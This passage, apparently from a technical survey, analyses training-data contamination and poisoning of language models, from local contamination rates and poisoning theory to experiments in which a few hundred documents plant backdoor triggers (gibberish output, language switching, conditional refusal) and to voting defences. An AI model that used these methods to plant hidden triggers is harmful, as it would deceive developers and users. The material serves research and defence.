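Since P_ε is within ε of P in total variation, a low contamination rate barely changes what an ideal model writes without a prompt. At a rate of 0.1%, about one document in a thousand would come from the contaminating source. But people usually give models a prompt, and a bound on the distribution of all documents only weakly constrains the distribution of the few that begin with that prompt.

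### The contamination rate in a single context

Let x be a context, such as the first fifty tokens of a document, and let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities that a clean document and a contaminating one begin with x. By Bayes' rule, the share of documents beginning with x that come from the contaminating distribution is

ε(x) = εq(x) / ((1 − ε)p(x) + εq(x)).

The numerator counts the contaminating documents that begin with x, and the denominator counts all documents that do. This is the local contamination rate. Splitting the ideal model's prediction for the next token y in the same way gives

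P_ε(y | x) = (1 − ε(x))P(y | x) + ε(x)Q(y | x).

This is Huber's model again, with ε(x) in place of ε. In context x, the prediction can differ from the clean one by as much as ε(x), however small ε is.

The ratio q(x)/p(x) measures how common the context is in contaminating text relative to clean text. With ε at 0.1%, a context equally common in both has a local rate of 0.1%. The local rate rises to 9.1% if the context is 100 times as common in contaminating text, and to 90.9% if it is 10,000 times as common.

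| q(x)/p(x) | ε = 0.01% | ε = 0.1% | ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.1% | 50.3% |
| 10,000 | 50.0% | 90.9% | 99.0% |

Cutting the overall rate tenfold, from 0.1% to 0.01%, reduces the local rate tenfold in the first row but only from 90.9% to 50.0% in the last.

The overall rate does limit how many contexts can be badly contaminated. If we weight each context of a given length by its frequency in the corpus, the local rates average to ε:

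Σ P_ε(x)ε(x) = Σ εq(x) = ε.

If a share s of contexts have a local rate of at least t, they add at least st to the average rate ε, so s can be at most ε/t. When ε is 0.1%, at most 0.2% of contexts can have a local rate of one half or higher. The same amount of bad text can have very different effects depending on how it is distributed. If it is spread evenly, every context has a local rate of 0.1%, but if it is fully concentrated, one context in a thousand is entirely contaminated and the rest are clean.

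The average weights contexts by their frequency in the training data, which may differ from their frequency among users' prompts. If users send certain prompts up to k times as often as those contexts occur in the training data, the limit rises to kε/t. For k = 100, the 0.2% becomes 20%. Someone who wants the contaminating text can choose such a prompt every time.

### How a prompt selects a source

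A single word rarely identifies its source, but a paragraph often does. Dividing ε(x) by 1 − ε(x) gives the odds that the context comes from Q, and taking logarithms turns the evidence from successive tokens into a sum:

ln[ε(x)/(1 − ε(x))] = ln[ε/(1 − ε)] + Σ ln[q(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) / p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})].

At a contamination rate of 0.1%, the sum starts at −6.9. If every token is twice as likely under Q as under P, the local rate reaches 51% after ten tokens and 99.9% after twenty. If every token is only 10% more likely under Q, it takes 73 tokens to reach even odds. Clean text lowers the sum. Because the starting point depends on the logarithm of ε, reaching the same local rate with a tenth as much bad text in the corpus takes only three or four more of the twice-as-likely tokens.

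Andreas tested whether a network learns to do this, using a toy corpus called an incoherent encyclopedia. Type A authors believe one set of propositions, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe everything in both. Each type writes about a third of the 10,000 documents. Each document lists ten propositions that its author believes, without naming the author's type. A small recurrent network that learned to predict this text reproduced the mixture, as maximum likelihood requires. Of its samples, 31% fitted type A, 33% fitted type B, and 36% fitted only type O.

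The network's internal state also encoded the author type. Andreas used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a network's internal state, to identify the type at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. If each token is one proposition, and the two sets are equally large and do not overlap, one type O document in 16 will have drawn its first five propositions from a single set by chance. The best possible accuracy is then 1 − (1/3)(1/16), or 97.9%, about what the probe achieved. When the network started from the average internal state for type A documents, it produced type A text 89% of the time. Each type wrote a third of the corpus, so the experiment did not include a rare source.

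Real chess games give a less tidy example. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a 50-million-parameter model to predict the next character in the move lists of 16 million online games. A probe on the trained model distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on the same network with random weights. The model learned to estimate skill because this helps predict the next move.

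That estimate also affects how well the model plays. It won 69.6% of games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish from the normal starting position, but only 16.7% after 20 random opening moves. When Karvonen shifted the model's internal state in the direction that separates strong players from weak ones, the win rate after random openings rose to 43.2%. The model may have treated the random moves as evidence of weak players and continued in the same style. The random positions may also have been harder for it, but the partial recovery suggests that lack of ability explains only part of the drop.

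A model can imitate a weak chess player without losing what it knows. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, a chess model that receives a player's rating and predicts that player's move. The study used positions in which the model blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones. At every rating, probes could detect 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, with about 96% accuracy. Retraining only the output layer raised the share of best moves in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 82.8%. The choice of positions favours this result, since the model could already solve all of them at some rating. Still, it is a clear case of a model's disposition changing while its knowledge remains.

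### False claims as things some people say

The same reasoning applies to false beliefs. Andreas imagines a model that has written "The best evidence that rutabegas are" and then happens to sample the word "sentient". To continue plausibly, it has to predict what else someone with this belief would say, even though the belief is false and presumably rare in the training data. Andreas argues that when the writers in a corpus disagree about a claim, we should not expect the model as a whole to hold any belief about it, because only the individual speakers it imitates have one.

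In this account, the model associates a minority belief with the contexts in which believers write, rather than becoming slightly less confident in the truth everywhere. The words of a claim may be weak evidence that the writer believes it. Only one of the five matches for "vaccines cause autism" described earlier asserted the claim, so if they were representative, the phrase alone would have a local contamination rate of about 20%. Style, the surrounding claims and the kind of website may be stronger evidence.

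In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), Joshi, Rando and colleagues looked for this effect in Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. Using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, they trained probes to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer truthfully. The best probes reached an F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and misses, of about 65%. The probes did better as the model processed more of the question. They beat guessing but were far from a reliable way to tell what kind of speaker the model was about to imitate.

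Fine-tuning, which means further training on a small dataset, gave stronger evidence. Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca on truthful answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on 164 others about unrelated facts. The share of truthful answers rose from 39.0% to 74.4%, while training on untruthful answers lowered it to 9.8%. Training on ordinary trivia questions did not help, so the gain did not come from getting used to the question format. Part of the gain may come from learning to answer "no", which is often right because many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54.2% to 59.4%, within the margin of error, while untruthful training lowered it to 30.7%.

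They then built a corpus of arithmetic to find out when truthfulness carries over between topics. Each invented operator had a true and a false meaning, and each of four agents wrote equations using one meaning or the other. In one version, two agents were mostly right about every operator and two were mostly wrong. In the other, each agent was right about different operators. A probe could predict whether the model would answer truthfully in the first version but had more difficulty in the second. This means that unreliable sources with common features can affect the local contamination rate on each other's topics. If an author writes about vaccines in a way that resembles contaminating text, this can affect what the model predicts about the moon landings.

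A model may also learn less from sources that have been wrong before. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on made-up aliases for 4,000 famous people. Statements such as "xyz is Cleopatra" carried one of two random tags. Statements with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers in the data, and statements with the other never did. The researchers then trained the model on accurate statements about new aliases, without any questions. The model answered questions about these aliases better when the statements had carried the tag that had been reliable in the first stage.

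The tags were meaningless strings, so the model must have learned the difference from the first stage. The effect was small but held up over 20 repetitions, appeared only in models with at least a billion parameters, and grew with model size. The model gave unreliable sources less weight but still absorbed some of what they said. On one test, statements with a tag the model had never seen influenced it more than statements with the reliable tag, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain why.

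### The likeliest answer and a million sampled ones

How much a given local rate matters depends on how the system chooses its output. Suppose clean text always gives one answer to a question and contaminating text always gives another. A system that outputs the most probable answer will give the contaminating one only when the local rate ε(x) exceeds one half. At an overall rate of 0.1%, the context would have to be 999 times as common in contaminating text as in clean text. The threshold is lower when clean writers disagree with each other. If their most common answer has a probability of only 30%, the system switches at a local rate of 23%.

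Sampling has no such threshold, because the system draws each answer with the probability that the model gives it. A 1% tendency to insult the user will produce about 10,000 insults in a million replies, even though an insult is never the most likely reply. Developers can reduce rare outputs by lowering the sampling temperature, which exaggerates the differences between probabilities. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling them, so a 1% option against a single 99% alternative falls to about 0.01%, which is still around 100 cases in a million.

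Each token that the model samples becomes part of the context for the next one. If the local rate is 1% and the model samples a token that is 100 times as likely in contaminating text, the rate jumps to about 50%. Averaged over all the tokens the model could have sampled, the rate stays at 1%, because most of them lower it slightly. When the two sources are easy to tell apart, a long sampled reply therefore tends to end up wholly in one style or the other, so a 1% rate gives about one thoroughly bad reply in a hundred rather than a little bad text in every reply.

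### Can a learner generate only clean text?

Maximum likelihood reproduces the contamination, but another method might produce new clean text from the same data. In 2024, Kleinberg and Mullainathan proposed a model that makes this question precise, called language generation in the limit. A language is any infinite set of strings. An adversary secretly chooses a target language from a known list and reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, the algorithm must output a string it has not yet seen. It succeeds if, from some point on, everything it outputs belongs to the target. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed that an algorithm can succeed for every countable list, meaning any finite or infinite list that can be numbered L₁, L₂ and so on, even though identifying the target is impossible for many such lists.

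*Generation from Noisy Examples* (2025) extended the model to data with a finite number of invalid strings. Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues allowed infinitely many in *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025). They proved that generation is possible for every countable list of languages if and only if the contaminated share of the examples tends to zero. The adversary may also omit valid strings, as long as infinitely many remain.

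Their algorithm ranks the candidate languages. It gives L₁ a tolerance of 1/4, L₂ a tolerance of 1/8 and so on, and demotes a language whenever the share of examples outside it exceeds its tolerance. The target eventually stops losing rank, because the share of examples outside it tends to zero. A language that keeps exceeding its tolerance keeps falling. The algorithm then takes as many languages from the top of the ranking as it can while keeping their overlap infinite, and outputs a new string from that overlap. Since the tolerances add up to one half, at least half of the examples so far belong to both the target and every language that stays above it. This keeps the overlap infinite, so the algorithm includes the target and, from some point on, outputs only valid strings.

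If the contaminated share stays constant, whether generation is possible depends on the list of candidate languages. If an adversary alternates between two languages with no strings in common, no algorithm can tell which is the target, just as no estimator of a mean works on an equal mixture. With more candidates, generation can fail at lower contamination rates. Suppose a tenth of the examples are contaminated. Generation is still possible with up to nine candidate languages, because at least a tenth of the examples belong to all nine. With ten, it can be impossible, as a variant of an example by Mehrotra and colleagues shows. Let each language consist of the whole numbers that do not end in one particular digit, and let the adversary present all whole numbers in order. The contaminated share settles at 10% for each of the ten languages. Every number ends in some digit, so any output is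 invalid for one of the ten possible targets.

Even where generation is possible, the guarantee is weak, because an algorithm could satisfy it for English by writing "I generated 1", "I generated 2" and so on forever. Mehrotra and colleagues also ask when an algorithm can cover a positive share of the target language, and find that this is much harder with contaminated data. For example, the target might be either the whole numbers or the primes. An adversary can list mostly primes and add the other numbers more and more rarely, so that every number eventually appears. The data are then clean if the target is the whole numbers, and their contaminated share tends to zero if the target is the primes. To avoid contaminants in both cases, the algorithm must eventually output only primes, so if the target is the whole numbers, it covers a vanishing share of them.

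Coverage becomes possible again if the adversary cannot present hard examples much too early. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest this may help explain the value of curriculum learning, which means training on easier material first. The theorem assumes a fixed order from easy to hard and a contaminated share that tends to zero, so it supports that idea only loosely.

The absolute number of bad examples matters under stricter definitions of success. In *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit*, Li and Zhang (2026) require the algorithm to succeed by a time that doesn't depend on the order of the examples. They show that a single invalid string then makes generation impossible for some collections, but that adding any finite number of others does no further harm. This applies only to uncountable collections, so it doesn't affect the countable ones discussed above.

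This setting differs greatly from that of real language models. A guarantee that holds in the limit may imply nothing about any finite amount of training data. *No-Regret Language Generation* (2026) tries to address this weakness. The algorithms also need information that no training run could provide, such as whether several languages have infinitely many strings in common. Finally, the theory sorts strings into valid and invalid ones, but whether a sentence is harmful can depend on its context.

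Requiring that errors eventually stop is also unrealistic. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) allows errors to continue forever as long as their frequency tends to zero, and finds that this can increase coverage when the adversary withholds much of the language. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) allows a constant error rate, and shows that for every such rate there are collections from which an algorithm can generate at that rate but no lower.

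Web text also doesn't come from an adversary who reveals one string at a time. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju (2026), in *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation*, study independent samples from an arbitrary distribution, which is closer to Huber's model. They count any string the distribution could produce as valid, including the contaminating text. Even then, no algorithm can reliably produce new valid strings without some assumption that connects the distribution to the list of languages.

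The positive theorem is hard to apply mainly because it requires the contaminated share to shrink as the corpus grows. In Huber's model, ε stays fixed, and a larger web crawl has no obvious reason to contain a smaller share of bad text. The theorem also describes a special algorithm that searches for strings valid under many hypotheses at once. A next-token predictor that fits the mixture perfectly will produce contaminating text at rate ε when generating from scratch, and at rate ε(x) in context x, however much data it is trained on.

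## Poisoning theory: when bad data is concentrated on one target

The local contamination rate can be high even when the overall rate is tiny, so an opponent who cares about only one context has good reason to put all the bad data there. Data poisoning theory is the study of how much damage this can do. Most of its theorems concern classifiers, which assign a label to each input. Next-token prediction is similar, with the context as the input and the next token as the label.

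### An opponent who knows the test question

*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the opponent first picks a distribution of labelled examples. Then n training examples and one test example are drawn from it. The opponent sees all of them and alters up to a share η of the training examples. The learner receives the altered sample, but not the test example, and produces a rule for labelling inputs. The learner fails if the rule mislabels the test input. As in adversarial contamination, η is a contamination rate, but here the opponent also knows the test example.

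How well a learner can do depends on how flexible its candidate rules are. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, d, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "everything above this threshold is positive" have a VC dimension of 1. They can give any single number either label, but they cannot make the smaller of two numbers positive and the larger one negative. Straight lines that divide a plane in two have a VC dimension of 3.

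*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) proves that if one of the candidate rules is perfect on clean data, the best achievable error is of order dη. To see where the factor d comes from, suppose that d rare kinds of input, with unrelated labels, each make up a share η of the data. The test example belongs to one of these kinds with probability dη. When it does, the opponent can replace nearly all the training examples of that kind, and the learner has to guess. The learner is therefore wrong about dη/2 of the time. With d = 1,000 and η = 0.01%, the error is about 5%, or 500 times η.

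The opponent prepares a new poisoned dataset for each test example, so this 5% is not the error rate of any single trained model. A developer trains a model on one corpus and uses it for millions of prompts. An opponent who had to poison that corpus in advance could spoil only one of the thousand rare kinds.

When no candidate rule is perfect, we measure the learner's excess error over the best one. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that the smallest achievable excess error is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors, until it reaches 1. Their argument starts with a single coin. The learner sees n tosses and must predict one more, which the opponent already knows. Let p be the coin's probability of heads, and let F(p) be the probability that the learner predicts heads after seeing clean tosses. Unless the learner does badly on clean data, F must rise from near 0 to near 1 as p goes from 1/2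 − √η to 1/2 + √η. We can divide this range into about 1/√η pieces of length 2η, so F must rise by at least about √η on one of them. The opponent chooses the p in the middle of that piece. It then makes the training tosses look as if they came from p − η if the test toss is heads, and from p + η if it is tails. Either way, the learner becomes more likely to predict the wrong answer, which adds an error of order √η. With a budget of η = 1%, the added error is about 10%, ignoring constants.

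A learner that always gives the same answer to the same data does much worse. The number of heads varies randomly by only about √n tosses, and at some value of p this variation determines the learner's answer. The opponent can then get either answer by altering about √n tosses, and can push the error close to 1. Chornomaz and colleagues avoid this with a learner that picks its rule at random, where a rule's probability falls exponentially with the number of training mistakes it makes. Altering a few examples then changes the probabilities only slightly. More data doesn't remove the remaining error, because for every learner there is a distribution on which an excess error of order √(dη) recurs as the sample grows.

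### One coin among a thousand

To bring in the factor d, Chornomaz and colleagues use d coins, each with its own probability of heads. Each example consists of a randomly chosen coin and the result of tossing it. A sample of n examples includes about n/d tosses of each coin. An opponent who knows which coin the test will use can spend the whole budget of ηn examples on it, so the altered share of its tosses is

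ηn / (n/d) = dη.

Suppose a corpus has 100 million examples, divided equally among 1,000 contexts. An opponent who can corrupt 0.01% of the corpus controls 10,000 examples. Spreading them evenly puts ten bad examples among the 100,000 in each context, while concentrating them in one context makes 10% of its examples bad.

Applying the one-coin result directly to this 10% leaves a gap in the proof. The opponent has to fix all the coins' probabilities in advance, and if these follow a pattern, the learner can use the untouched coins to work out the target coin's probability. Chornomaz and colleagues close the gap by drawing each probability independently at random, so the other coins provide no information about the target. The lower bound therefore describes contexts that have nothing in common. Contexts in language do share structure, so a model that has seen correct arithmetic in a million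 places has some protection against wrong sums in one of them. Shared structure can also do harm, and in experiments by Joshi and colleagues, a model carried an agent's unreliability from one topic to another.

The factor d also makes these bounds useless for very large models. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the upper bound guarantees nothing once dη reaches 1. The VC dimension of standard neural networks grows at least roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. If d is 3 billion, dη reaches 1 when η is one in 3 billion, or about eight of the 24.5 billion documents in FineWeb. Real corpora contain far more harmful pages than that, and models trained on them still answer most questions sensibly. The VC dimension depends on all the labellings a network could produce, including ones that training on ordinary text would never produce. The lower bound doesn't prove that large models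 are fragile, because it relies on a distribution constructed to be hard to learn.

### Planting a signal

A more useful bound replaces d with the rarity of the target context. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, consider gig workers who want a platform's classifier to treat them favourably. A share α of the people in the data form a collective. Each member adds a signal to their own data, such as an odd formatting mark in a résumé, and changes its label to a chosen target. The success rate S(α) is the probability that the trained classifier gives the target label to a new person's data once it carries the signal. If the classifier always picks the most probable label in its training distribution, then

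S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · Δ · ξ.

Here α is the contamination rate, and ξ is the share of the original data that already carries the signal. Δ, which measures resistance, is the largest gap between the original probabilities of the most likely label and the target label, across all inputs with the signal. It is at most 1. If Δ is 1, one person in a million carries the signal by chance, and one in 100,000 belongs to the collective, then the subtracted term is about 0.1, and the collective succeeds at least 90% of the time.

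The local contamination rate explains how such a small group can win. Among 10 million people, 100 belong to the collective and about 10 others carry the signal by chance, so the collective supplies about 91% of the examples with the signal. A majority would be enough if the signal had only one form, but the signal can combine with many inputs, and outsiders may outnumber the collective in some combinations. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) compares the collective with outsiders separately for each combination. Its tighter bound rises in steps as the collective grows and wins more combinations.

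Real classifiers are not optimal. Let τ be the largest total variation distance, at any input, between the label probabilities in the training data and those for which the classifier would be optimal. The 2023 paper allowed for this by subtracting τ/(1 − τ). Gauthier and colleagues report a problem in that part of the proof, and Hardt and colleagues corrected it in a 2024 revision. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, by Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), gives a bound for several groups. For a single group it becomes

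S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · ξ · (Δ + 2τ)/(1 − 2τ).

With τ at 10%, the guarantee in the example falls from 90% to 85%. An imperfect classifier offers little protection against a very rare signal because the correction multiplies ξ.

The attack is much easier when members can change the label as well as add the signal. If they can only add the signal to data that already have the target label, the bound for an optimal classifier becomes 1 − ((1 − p)/(pα))ξ, where p is the lowest probability of the target label at any input. When p is 10%, the collective in the example would need to be nine times as large to keep its 90% guarantee. Someone writing a web page chooses both the context and the words that follow it, which is closer to the case where members can change the label.

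### Fewer than 125 résumés

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on 29,783 freelancers' résumés, using 25,000 for training and the rest for testing. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to tag each résumé with up to ten IT skills. The signal was a small dash, inserted every 20 words, that appeared nowhere else in the corpus. When the collective could change both text and labels, it consistently controlled the model's output with well under 0.5% of the training data (125 résumés).

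When the attack could change only the text, it needed about 10% of the résumés in the target category, or between 1% and 5% of the whole dataset, depending on how common the category was. Even then, it could reliably get the target skill onto the model's list but not always to the top. Assigning random labels to a small part of the data made the top position much easier to reach, as the theory predicts, because it weakened the competing evidence.

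Since the dash was unique, ξ was zero, and the bound guarantees success for a collective of any size, even a single résumé. In the experiment, however, success rose along an S-shaped curve as the collective grew, and it was lower when training was shorter. The theorem assumes that the classifier has already learned the training distribution, but a real model has to learn the signal from the examples it sees. So when no clean data compete with the signal, the number of bad examples can matter more than their share.

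Manoj and Blum (2021) reach a similar conclusion about backdoors, which are planted behaviours set off by a rare input called the trigger. According to Hardt and colleagues, Manoj and Blum prove that a fixed number of bad examples can plant a backdoor in a two-class problem if the model has enough memorization capacity. Memorization capacity is roughly the model's ability to learn labels for inputs unlike the normal data. Gauthier and colleagues add that linear models with more parameters than they need have more of this capacity. For example, if a feature is zero in every clean example, those examples don't affect its weight in a linear model. The opponent can then set that weight freely, even if another billion clean examples are added.

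*The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action* (Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues, 2024) finds that a collective's effective size depends heavily on the learning algorithm. One of the algorithms covered is stochastic gradient descent, which is the standard way to train neural networks and tends to favour simple patterns.

### How much poison can a defence tolerate?

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit on how much poisoning any defence can tolerate. For a given input, let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner can reliably find the right label. The conjecture is that with N training examples, no defence can tolerate more than N/n insertions and deletions, up to a constant factor. If this is right, anything that takes more data to learn is easier to poison. For example, if so few documents mention a fact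 that a learner needs a million randomly chosen ones to pick it up, about a thousand changes to a corpus of a billion documents could overturn it.

A simple defence comes close to this limit. We split the data into N/n separate parts, train a model on each, and let the models vote. Each bad example affects only one model, so the opponent has to corrupt roughly half the parts. Wang and colleagues tried this with image classifiers, using altered copies of the training images so that each model needed less data. The number of bad examples the vote could provably withstand doubled on one dataset and tripled on another. The defence would be very expensive for pretraining, because each part would have to be large enough to train a competent language model.

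The reasoning behind the conjecture again involves two distributions that call for different answers but are hard to tell apart because the total variation distance between them, δ, is small. A learner needs at least about 1/δ clean examples to distinguish them, while an opponent can make them indistinguishable by altering a share δ of the data. If δ is 0.1%, the learner needs at least about 1,000 clean examples, and the opponent can succeed by altering one example in a thousand.

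Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for several kinds of task but leave the general case open. In one task, a learner must memorize the labels of m unrelated inputs. It needs on the order of m examples to learn any particular label, and an opponent can defeat it by altering about 1/m of the training data. In another, the inputs of each class follow a normal distribution in many dimensions.

As worded, the conjecture cannot hold for every task with noisy labels. Suppose a task has only one input, and 51% of its examples carry the right label. A learner needs about 4,100 examples to identify the majority label with 90% reliability, so N/n is about 0.02% of the data. But in a very large sample, an opponent would have to relabel about 1% of the examples to overturn the majority. This gap widens as the majority gets narrower, so a constant factor cannot make up for it. The conjecture is more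 plausible for rare facts than for questions on which many sources disagree.

### Raising the average error

In indiscriminate poisoning, the opponent doesn't know the test example and tries to raise the overall error rate, which is much harder. Suppose that a perfect rule exists and that the learner picks the rule with the fewest mistakes on the altered data. The perfect rule makes at most ηn mistakes on that data, so the chosen rule does too. The chosen rule may also be wrong on the original versions of the ηn altered examples, so it makes at most 2ηn mistakes on the original sample. With enough data, its error on new examples is therefore at most about 2η, without the factor d. With η = 0.01% and d = 1,000, the average error is at most about 0.02%, whereas a targeted attack could reach 5% in the earlier example.

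Some distributions are even more resistant to poisoning. Suppose a linear classifier has to separate two equally large classes, one tightly grouped at −1 on a line and the other at +1. A boundary between the groups makes at most ηn mistakes on the altered data, while one that puts a whole group on the wrong side makes at least (1/2 − η)n. A learner that minimizes mistakes will therefore classify both groups correctly as long as η is below 25%. If the inputs are spread evenly across the boundary, the opponent can cause an error of order η by shifting the boundary slightly.

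The learner's method also matters. If it fits the line by least squares, one extreme point can move the boundary a long way, just as one mistyped measurement can move a mean. Linear classifiers have efficient learning methods with strong guarantees. Hanneke and colleagues cite a 2014 result by Awasthi, Balcan and Long that is nearly optimal among these, though it requires restrictions on the data distribution.

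### Bad text without an attacker

The signal-planting theorem applies when many people write the same kind of thing in the same rare context, even if nobody planned it. Online communities often do this. Members of a conspiracy forum, for example, may share a vocabulary that few outsiders use and follow it with similar claims. In the theorem's terms, ξ is then small, and even a small α can be enough. The communities need not know about each other. In the 2025 bound by Battiloro and colleagues, other groups reduce a group's guaranteed success only when they attach a different label to the same signal.

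Uncoordinated writers, however, are less consistent than a collective, and inconsistency can greatly reduce the effect. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) repeated the résumé experiment with members who misunderstood their instructions and used the wrong character or put it in the wrong place. In some cases, success fell from nearly 100% to under 60%. A collective contributing 0.25% of the data, with a tenth of its members making mistakes, did better than one contributing 0.5% with 40% making mistakes. The larger collective still contributed more correct examples (0.3% of the data against 0.225%), so its faulty examples seem to have undermined the correct ones. Harmful web text varies in wording and often contradicts itself, which should weaken it in the same way.

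The theory also assumes that the members of a collective are a random sample of the population before they change their data. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this assumption, but its guarantees weaken in proportion to how unusual the members are. People who write abuse are probably not a random sample, and their texts may differ from other people's in topic, tone and spelling as well as in the abuse itself. These differences make the texts easier for a model to distinguish, which tends to confine their influence to prompts that resemble them.

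The worst-case results apply least well to ordinary harmful content. The opponent in the targeted model can concentrate all its bad data wherever the test question falls. At the 4 or 5% contamination rates measured in web text, it could overwhelm any context that makes up less than a few per cent of the corpus. But people wrote ordinary harmful pages before anyone chose the prompt, and had no reason to look for places where clean text was scarce. Most such pages probably add to contexts that already contain a lot of similar material.

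Some contexts still have very little data. If only five pages mention an obscure chemist and four of them repeat a false rumour, the local contamination rate is 80%, whether or not anyone spread the rumour deliberately.

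## Poisoning experiments: share of the data or number of documents

Larger models usually train on more text, so if an attack's success depended on the contamination rate, attackers would need more poisoned documents as models grew. Zhang and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the training data, which would be 12 million tokens in a corpus of 12 billion and 260 million in one of 260 billion. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough at every model size.

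### The same 250 documents in corpora of different sizes

Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size had a corpus of about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a fixed amount of computation. The two smaller sizes also had corpora half and twice as large, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus and trained three models for every combination. The intended backdoor would make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

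The measure of success was the difference in perplexity between the text each model wrote with the trigger and without it. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the tokens are, and an increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged. Using 250 poisoned documents raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, while the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. The effect hardly changed across model sizes, even though the poisoned share fell more than twentyfold.

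The experiments place the threshold only roughly, between 100 and 250 documents, and it could move within that range as models grow. In most of the runs, model size and corpus size rose together. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could hide a small weakening of the poison by the extra clean text. Only the runs with half and double corpora vary the amount of data at a fixed model size, and they cover a fourfold range.

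Experiments on existing models took less compute and covered a wider range of settings. Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that switches its output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. The model needed more poisoned samples when many fell into the same batch, the group of examples it processes before each update. Souly and colleagues suspect that learning the backdoor takes a certain number of successive updates, regardless of how many poisoned samples each update includes.

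They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. A curve fitted to the results gives the success rate as

S = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit equally well. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the language-switching backdoor, success passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples across the same range of dataset sizes.

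The number of poisoned examples an attack needs is constant only for a given training method. Lowering GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a sixteenth of its highest setting raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

Clean training after the poisoning also weakened the backdoors. In Pythia, the success rate fell slowly, at a pace that depended on how the poison had been distributed. In Llama, when all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 later clean examples brought the rate close to zero. Souly and colleagues then simulated safety training with German questions answered in English, which directly oppose the language switch. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 of these examples cut the success rate to below 30%, and in Pythia, 2,000 brought it almost to zero. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted could not choose examples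 that oppose it so directly, and Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish backdoors survived ordinary post-training.

### Why extra clean text did not dilute the trigger

The local contamination rate explains most of this. If clean documents never contain the trigger, the local rate is 100% in any context that includes it, however small the overall rate ε is. Adding a billion clean documents would lower ε, but the attacker would still supply all the evidence about what follows the trigger.

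This would change if ordinary text also used the trigger. Suppose it appeared naturally once in every billion tokens. A corpus of 12 billion tokens would then contain 12 clean uses and 250 poisoned ones, a local rate of about 95%. A corpus of 260 billion tokens would contain 260 clean uses and the same 250 poisoned ones, and the local rate would drop to 49%. A constant number of documents should therefore be enough only for triggers that almost never appear in clean text.

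The local rate was just as high with 100 documents as with 250, so it doesn't explain why 100 failed. It describes an ideal fit to the corpus, but a real model must first learn the pattern, as in the résumé experiment by Hardt and colleagues. The backdoor's decay under clean training also departs from the ideal. Text without the trigger provides no evidence against the backdoor, so a perfect learner would keep it. But a neural network uses the same parameters for many purposes, and later updates can disturb them.

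### What a better defence could achieve

The constant number of documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments is compatible with the Lethal Dose Conjecture, which implies that the best possible defence should tolerate twenty times as much poison when there is twenty times as much data. Souly and colleagues used ordinary training, which does nothing to limit the influence of a few documents. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier result that attacks are defendable when the number of bad examples grows more slowly than the dataset, a condition that a constant 250 documents meets.

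A larger corpus makes the voting defence described earlier more practical. If a developer split the corpus into 501 parts and trained a model on each, 250 poisoned documents could affect at most 250 models, leaving a majority of 251 unaffected. With 260 billion tokens, each model would train on only about 520 million, less than a tenth of the smallest corpus in the experiment. With twenty times as much text, each would train on about 10 billion, though it would still be far weaker than a single model trained on the whole corpus.

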